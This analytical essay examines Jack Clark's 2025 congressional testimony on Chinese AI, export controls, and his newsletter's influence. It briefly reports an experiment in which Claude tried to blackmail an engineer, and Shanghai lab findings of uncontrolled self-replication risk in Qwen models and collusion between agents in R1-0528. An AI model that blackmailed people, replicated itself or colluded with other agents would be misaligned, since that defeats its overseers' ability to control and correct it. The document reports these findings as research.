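Clark's most concrete evidence came from Anthropic's tests of the original R1 and R1-0528, the version DeepSeek released in May 2025. He estimated that both models were about six months behind the US frontier when they were released.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup in training another AI model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6), 200% (Opus 4) |
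| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Sonnet 3.7), over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
| Refusals on 24 dangerous biology questions | not given | 4 | 12 and 13 (the two Claude 4 models) |

An experienced human engineer achieved a 400% speedup on the first test. R1-0528 improved most on hacking challenges. Its success rate on one of ten hard challenges rose from 0% to about 40%, but Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, still did better on six of the ten.

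On these figures, DeepSeek was, if anything, more than six months behind. R1-0528 did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model at speeding up training, and no better on most of the other biology tests. But Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own on private tests. Clark argued that the secrecy is useful because developers can't train for a test they haven't seen. That is true, but it also means outsiders can't check the result.

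He did report an exception, which was that R1 outscored the newest Claude models on the hardest questions from one test about biological weapons, and all of them beat human experts. He gave this result one sentence and no scores. Elsewhere in the same statement, he wrote that Anthropic would consider the capability worthy of national-security attention if a model outscored frontier American models on these tests. By that standard, he should have discussed the result in more detail.

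The difference in refusals, eight or nine out of 24 questions, is probably not due to chance, but Claude still answered about half of the questions. Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark repeated the numbers in his reply but did not correct her.

### His written answers

Clark was more specific about chips in *Questions for the Record* (2025), the answers he submitted on 10 September. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again three months later. Clark said he was "very concerned". He stressed memory, which matters most when a model is answering users or writing out long chains of thought. He cited an outside estimate that the H20 was about 20% better than the banned H100 at this work and twice as good as Huawei's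 Ascend 910C. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in one quarter.

This was better than his answer at the hearing, where Representative Ritchie Torres asked whether the original controls had a fatal flaw, since China could still buy chips with excellent memory bandwidth. Clark replied only that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

Some of his other evidence was weaker. He wrote that R1 had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to six, but he also put its May version six months behind, so his own tests show no recovery in that lead. He cited delays to DeepSeek's next model, reportedly after failed training on Huawei chips, as a sign that the controls were working. They may well have been working against DeepSeek, but two months earlier he had called Moonshot's Kimi K2 the most powerful open-weight model available, so one company's delay is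 weak evidence about China as a whole.

Clark also used one number in two ways. In one answer, he said Chinese labs need up to four times as much compute as American ones to reach the same level. In another, he said DeepSeek "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage", which sounds as if it has a quarter of the chips. The figure came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who was estimating how much less efficient Chinese training methods were. Liang separately named the chip embargo as his main problem, which supports Clark's argument better than the misused figure does.

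### Do efficient Chinese models show that controls fail?

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had exposed the limits of the controls, because scarcity encouraged Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

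Dario Amodei, chief executive of Clark's employer, Anthropic, replied the same January in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that AI training keeps getting cheaper, that V3 was roughly on the existing trend, and that companies spend what they save on better models. Lennart Heim of RAND added that DeepSeek had been able to buy H800s legally before the 2023 rule, and that controls take time to have an effect.

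Suppose a lab's effective compute is its stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A Chinese lab with a quarter of its American rival's chips can match it if its methods are four times as efficient. But DeepSeek published its methods, and once the American lab adopts them, it again has four times as much effective compute. So efficiency doesn't make chips irrelevant. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would mean that a lab with a quarter of the chips reaches any given level about a year after its rival. On this model, the controls delay Chinese labs by about a year, which matters a great deal if Clark's first premise is right and much less if it isn't.

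DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that the first rule had allowed, so the model is poor evidence against controls in general and for the success of the early ones.

Villasenor also worried that controls would create customers for non-American chips. Huawei has gained from them. But China's 2017 plan already listed high-end chips as a weakness, so Beijing had reason to build an industry anyway, and progress has been slow. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* projects that no Chinese chip will match the H100 before the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia released it, and that Nvidia's best chip that year will have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. The objection that controls would backfire fails for 2026 and 2027, the period Clark cared about, though it could still prove right over ten years.

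### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back. In a 2025 submission on the Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era rule that set chip limits by country, Anthropic asked for changes that would limit China's access to computing and ensure that the AI build-out happens in America "and by American firms". Anthropic also needs the chips. At the hearing Clark agreed that companies like his had an insatiable appetite for them, and said, "We keep buying more compute than we have ever projected". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that AI companies' leaders consistently say chip manufacturing capacity is the bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 that Nvidia has since sold to China, so capacity used for Chinese orders may leave less for American buyers.

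Nvidia, which wants to sell its chips to everyone, attacked Anthropic in 2025 over its support for chip export controls. In May it accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. In June Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it.

None of this shows that Clark is wrong, and Nvidia has at least as much money at stake on the other side. Clark's financial interest matters more for claims that readers can't check, such as those based on private tests, than for claims about the H20's memory, which anyone can look up.

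### What chip controls can't stop

In January 2025 Clark wrote that R1's free reasoning samples made existing forms of control "moot". In June he told Congress that "this all runs through compute."

Clark hadn't changed his mind about how skills spread. In *Import AI 422*, published a month after the hearing, Clark (2025) covered a study of AI persuasion with 76,977 participants. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Clark concluded that developers could use a powerful model to train a cheap or free one in the same skill, and that this was probably true of biological weapons and hacking as well. He included himself among the policy people who concentrate on frontier models.

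The two positions are compatible only if they concern different dangers. Controls can still hinder a state, which needs chips for training and for running models at scale. But a small group that wants help with a pathogen needs only one copy of a good enough model, which it can download. Clark presented chip controls to Congress as a way to "control the proliferation of powerful AI systems", yet they do least to prevent the kind he had described in his newsletter. His proposal to restrict model weights wouldn't fix this, because American law can't recall weights that a Chinese company has already published. The objection therefore succeeds against controls as a way to prevent misuse, but not as a way to stay ahead of the Chinese state.

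### Are the risks unmanageable in China?

A report in the same issue of the newsletter is hard to reconcile with his third premise. Clark wrote that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, deception, self-replication and other dangers. He found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between these risks and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google study, and called this reassuring.

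The Shanghai researchers also criticised Chinese models by name. They found the greatest risk of uncontrolled replication in Alibaba's Qwen series, and the most collusion between AI agents in R1-0528. Clark had told Dunn that Americans wouldn't know about dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, but a Chinese state-backed laboratory published these findings in English.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quoted Clark's headline, "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and replied that this belief "deserves caution". That is fair, since a research paper doesn't bind a company. Clark pointed out that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American labs, had published no policy on testing for dangerous capabilities. But *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes Chinese testing requirements for consumer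 products that are stricter than anything in American law, and national standards that cover loss of control.

Safety also varies among American companies. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's lead in safety. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI finds those two companies' models hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still.

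Clark's sentence is defensible if "we" means the US government, which has no authority over Chinese labs. But the argument also depends on Chinese developers managing the risks substantially worse than American ones would. His R1 results support this for DeepSeek, but his own newsletter counts against it for Chinese developers in general.

### Chip policy and the gap since 2025

After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is nearly nine times the estimated 100,000 chips smuggled into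 China in 2024, a figure another witness cited at Clark's hearing.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was a large part of the reason. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, hoping to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Clark had warned that selling China better chips would help it catch up, but he hadn't considered that its government might refuse most of them.

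Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. That same week the Commerce Department restricted sales to overseas data centres that might serve Chinese companies, and began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule addresses a loophole Clark had raised at the hearing, when he said cloud platforms must not accidentally sell compute to rivals.

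Meanwhile, Chinese models kept improving. Bloomberg Intelligence put their average performance gap with US models at 10% to 15% over the year before May 2026, then at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* measured the gap in time instead. More recently, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could grow to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Percentages can't be converted into months, but most of these figures are consistent with Clark's "a few months behind".

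The evidence doesn't settle whether the controls work. The gap narrowed to 6% when hardly any H200s had arrived, which supports the critics. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been if China had had unlimited chips, and some of China's progress depends on American technology. In a December 2026 post, tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. They single out distillation as important and fixable. If they are right, the most useful control to add may be on access to American models, which was only a small part of what Clark asked Congress for.

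## How far did he shape Western views of Chinese AI?

There is less evidence that Clark influenced Western views of Chinese AI than one would expect from the size of his audience. Being right would not show that he changed anyone's mind, so the evidence has to come from people who used his words or acted on his advice.

That audience was also much smaller when he wrote about lip-reading and PanGu-α. An OECD biography from his time as OpenAI's policy director gives *Import AI* "more than ten thousand" readers. *About*, the biography on Clark's own site, gives 70,000 a week, still well short of today's figure. These numbers presumably all come from Clark, and they don't show how many subscribers read the Chinese items or believed them.

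### Quotations in the press

In June 2021 VentureBeat reported on WuDao 2.0, a model family from Beijing, and explained it using Clark's term "model diffusion", meaning the spread of GPT-3-style models to many companies and states. VentureBeat listed similar projects in Russia, France and South Korea, and cited Clark's observation that countries care how such models represent their cultures. The article called him OpenAI's policy director, but he had left the company in 2020, according to a profile in Entrepreneur.

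VentureBeat's reporter had borrowed both a term and an explanation from Clark, but used his idea that many countries were acquiring the same technology to introduce a story about a race. The article moved on to "AI nationalism", quoted the former Google chief Eric Schmidt on a "national emergency", and ended with the work America must do to close the gap with other powers. It also treated WuDao 2.0 as a single giant model, an error that Ding and Xiao later corrected.

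By 2025 journalists were quoting Clark as an executive. At the Hill & Valley Forum that spring, he called the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" and said the company was six to eight months behind American labs, mainly because it lacked computing power. Benzinga dropped the "perhaps a bit" from its headline, *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*. Three months earlier, Clark had written in a headline that DeepSeek made AI proliferation "guaranteed". The two statements are compatible, since a model can trail the best and still spread everywhere, but someone who saw only Benzinga's story would have come away reassured.

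Some of his influence was on people who write about AI for a living. Willison, whose blog is aimed at programmers, quoted him on DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The journalist who wrote the Entrepreneur profile recalls asking Clark how to find better AI stories and often being told to "just read the research papers". The journalist thinks this was good advice, though it was not specific to China. Clark also posts on X, but there is no well-documented case of a post there changing how the press covered a Chinese model.

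### DeepSeek's founder answers him

The best-documented case began in China in July 2024, when Waves, a Chinese business outlet, interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Waves introduced the company with praise from three American sources. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, thought the DeepSeek-V2 paper might be the best of the year. Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, had applied the paper's training setup to his own models. Waves also quoted Clark's line about Chinese AI models joining drones and electric cars.

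The interviewer then asked Liang about another of Clark's remarks, that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards". "There are no wizards," Liang answered. He said his staff were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. Later that year ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, published the exchange in English for Western readers in *Deepseek*.

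Waves had used Clark as proof that Silicon Valley took a Chinese company seriously. But Liang said V2 was "quite ordinary" by American standards and had surprised people there because a Chinese company had made it.

Clark in turn drew on Liang's remarks. The fourfold compute figure in Clark's written answers to the House committee goes back to the same interview, in which Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the compute because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Clark relied on a Chinese journalist for this sort of evidence, which reading arXiv every week doesn't turn up.

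### The AI Index and policy papers

Clark also helped develop Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI, and sat on its steering committee. The 2025 edition compared American and Chinese models on standard tests of general knowledge, image understanding, maths and coding, and found that the gap was generally closing. The Index probably reached officials who don't read weekly newsletters. But a committee and a staff produce it, so nobody can say how much of its treatment of China is due to Clark.

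His CSET biography mentions the Aspen Strategy Group and events with the Army Cyber Institute and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. These gave him good access to policymakers, but there is no public account of them acting differently as a result. His study of re-ID research for CSET is a firmer contribution because it gave a figure for China's share of the field that others could check and use.

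Specialists did not treat the newsletter as a substitute for research. In April 2023, two years after Clark had covered M6 and PanGu-α, Ding and Xiao wrote that they knew of no in-depth English-language analysis of China's large models. That seems fair, since Clark's items run to a few paragraphs. Ding and Xiao also set out to correct a "prevailing impression in the West" that there was less discussion of AI ethics in China. Clark had given his readers that impression in his item on M6. He may have reinforced it, but such a widespread impression probably had many other sources.

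Think tanks do use newsletters. In its March 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington cited Ben Thompson on whether DeepSeek had really used H800 chips, Nathan Lambert on what its training cost, and SemiAnalysis on how many chips it owned. The clearest policy use of *Import AI* on China came from the China Media Project, which quoted Clark's headline about shared safety risks to disagree with it.

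### What Congress took up

By June 2025, some members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or their staff, evidently knew Clark and his work. Introducing him at a hearing that month, the chairman, John Moolenaar, said he wrote "a widely-followed newsletter on AI and geopolitics". Neal Dunn referred to "one of your recent newsletters", and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, recalled something Clark had told members at an earlier meeting.

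But the newsletter item Dunn had in mind was about the experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and he seemed unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. Members asked Clark about chips, DeepSeek's safety, electricity, jobs and whether the states should regulate AI, but none asked about a Chinese research paper.

Most of the committee members had made up their minds about China beforehand. The committee had already investigated DeepSeek. Moolenaar had introduced a bill to track exported chips, and he and Krishnamoorthi were introducing another that day to keep Chinese models out of the federal government. Asked to agree with the second bill's aim, Clark said it sounded "eminently sensible" but that he would want to read the details. When Nathaniel Moran asked what was the most important thing America wasn't doing, Clark said electrical power, and Moran replied that he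 had met energy companies that morning. Clark lent authority to proposals the members already liked, which can help a bill advance without changing anyone's view.

Two of the members made claims about Chinese AI that contradicted Clark's own newsletter, and he corrected neither. Ashley Hinson said that China's labs were "simply not competing" but copying American work, a year after Clark had described DeepSeek's original methods. Zach Nunn called Zhipu "a new AI group", though Zhipu had helped build GLM-130B in 2022.

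A shared phrase can also be misleading evidence of Clark's influence. Another witness, Mark Beall, told the committee that DeepSeek was "our Sputnik moment", the same comparison Clark had made in 2017 about AlphaGo and China. But Clark had taken it from the New York Times, and people in Washington use it for many things.

Observers remembered the hearing for other reasons. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks. Wildeford picked out Krishnamoorthi's warning about a rogue AI army, Dunn's worry about models with hidden behaviour, and Moran's question about AI systems that do their own research, all of which concern dangers from AI built in any country.

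Mowshowitz liked those questions too, but thought most of the talk was rhetoric about democracy and authoritarianism. He joked that Clark's lines about democratic and authoritarian AI were something witnesses are "now required to say by law". He also complained that Clark, though often helpful, "constantly pulled back from the brink" when he could have told members how serious the risks were. If Mowshowitz is right, the committee influenced what Clark said about China at least as much as he influenced its members. This judgment is a little harsh, because Clark's written statement contained test results the members couldn't have found elsewhere, though they hardly asked about them.

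### Why DeepSeek still came as a surprise

The shock DeepSeek caused in January 2025 suggests that Clark had not shaped general opinion about Chinese AI. By 27 January its app had become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its value in a day. Clark had praised DeepSeek's V2 model in May 2024 and told readers to expect more like it. Yet CSIS wrote in March 2025 that six months earlier, hardly anyone in the West except "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of the company. *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, Fortune, 29 January 2025) described the cofounder, Liang, as relatively unknown until the week before.

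According to CSIS, DeepSeek's gains in cost and performance continued trends that researchers had known about for years, and the surprise was that a Chinese lab had produced them. This makes the evidence above stronger, because Clark had been making that very point.

The market is an imperfect test, though, because Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips people expect AI companies to buy. An investor who knew DeepSeek's work well could still have been unsure how cheap models would affect demand. The timing was also bad. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* points out that the company released V3 the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and that the West took about a week to grasp what R1 meant. Clark was no faster, as his issue on R1 is dated 27 January, the day of the crash.

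Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford and DigiChina, that "keen analysts" had followed DeepSeek's early development but that its success was unexpected in broader American discourse. Clark was one of those analysts, and many of his readers probably were too.

### Gwern's bear case

Even people who knew about DeepSeek disagreed about what it meant. In November 2024 the essayist Gwern set out what he called "an extreme bear case" in *The State of Chinese AI*. He argued that smugglers could get Nvidia's chips into China, but only in small lots scattered around the country, while a frontier model requires a huge, well-integrated cluster under one owner for months. In his view, Chinese labs therefore competed on price and copied whatever the West had just done. Their founders had little reason to try anything bolder, because they feared political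 trouble and might have to repay investors out of their own savings. He thought China would always be "just 6 months behind", even if America dropped its sanctions.

Gwern knew DeepSeek's models and thought they were very cheap and good for some things, but he wanted to know where the original Chinese breakthroughs were. Clark had described one six months earlier, the attention method in DeepSeek-V2.

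Gwern hedged, saying that he knew no Mandarin and didn't necessarily believe all this too strongly, and he gave readers three checks. After six months, they should ask where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from; after 12, which country had the best AI data centre; and after 18, whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest work because it was undeniably better. Gwern was wrong on the first within three months, because of R1. He was almost certainly right on the second and, judging by May 2026, when American models still led, right on the third. He was therefore wrong about originality but about right on the gap, which he put at six months and Clark put at "a few months". They disagreed mainly about whether a gap of that size was a reason to worry.

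### Other interpreters of Chinese AI

Clark wrote about DeepSeek early. His item on V2 appeared two months before the Waves interview and about half a year before ChinaTalk translated that interview and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". But ChinaTalk had also followed the company since before R1, as it notes in *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In August 2024, Omaar argued in *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, that Chinese language models were closing the gap and that it was probably only a matter of time before China caught up. She also noted that Chinese researchers published the most AI papers, but that their papers were cited less than American ones.

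The others often had better sources than he did. DigiChina translated the whole of the 2017 plan, which Clark had covered in one sentence. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, *ChinAI*, translates what Chinese researchers and officials write for one another. For their 2023 study, Ding and Xiao interviewed people at leading Chinese labs and read discussions on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. They found anxiety that OpenAI's refusal to serve China would shut the country out of the new technology, along with pride in home-grown models and chips. CSET counted papers, while Clark picked examples. His advantage was that he read new papers quickly, understood the engineering and explained it to people who would never have looked for a China newsletter.

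These writers shared many readers, so it is impossible to say how much Clark changed specialist opinion. After January 2025, the models probably caused much of the change. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. In September, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models there, and 63% of new modified models uploaded to the site were based on Chinese originals.
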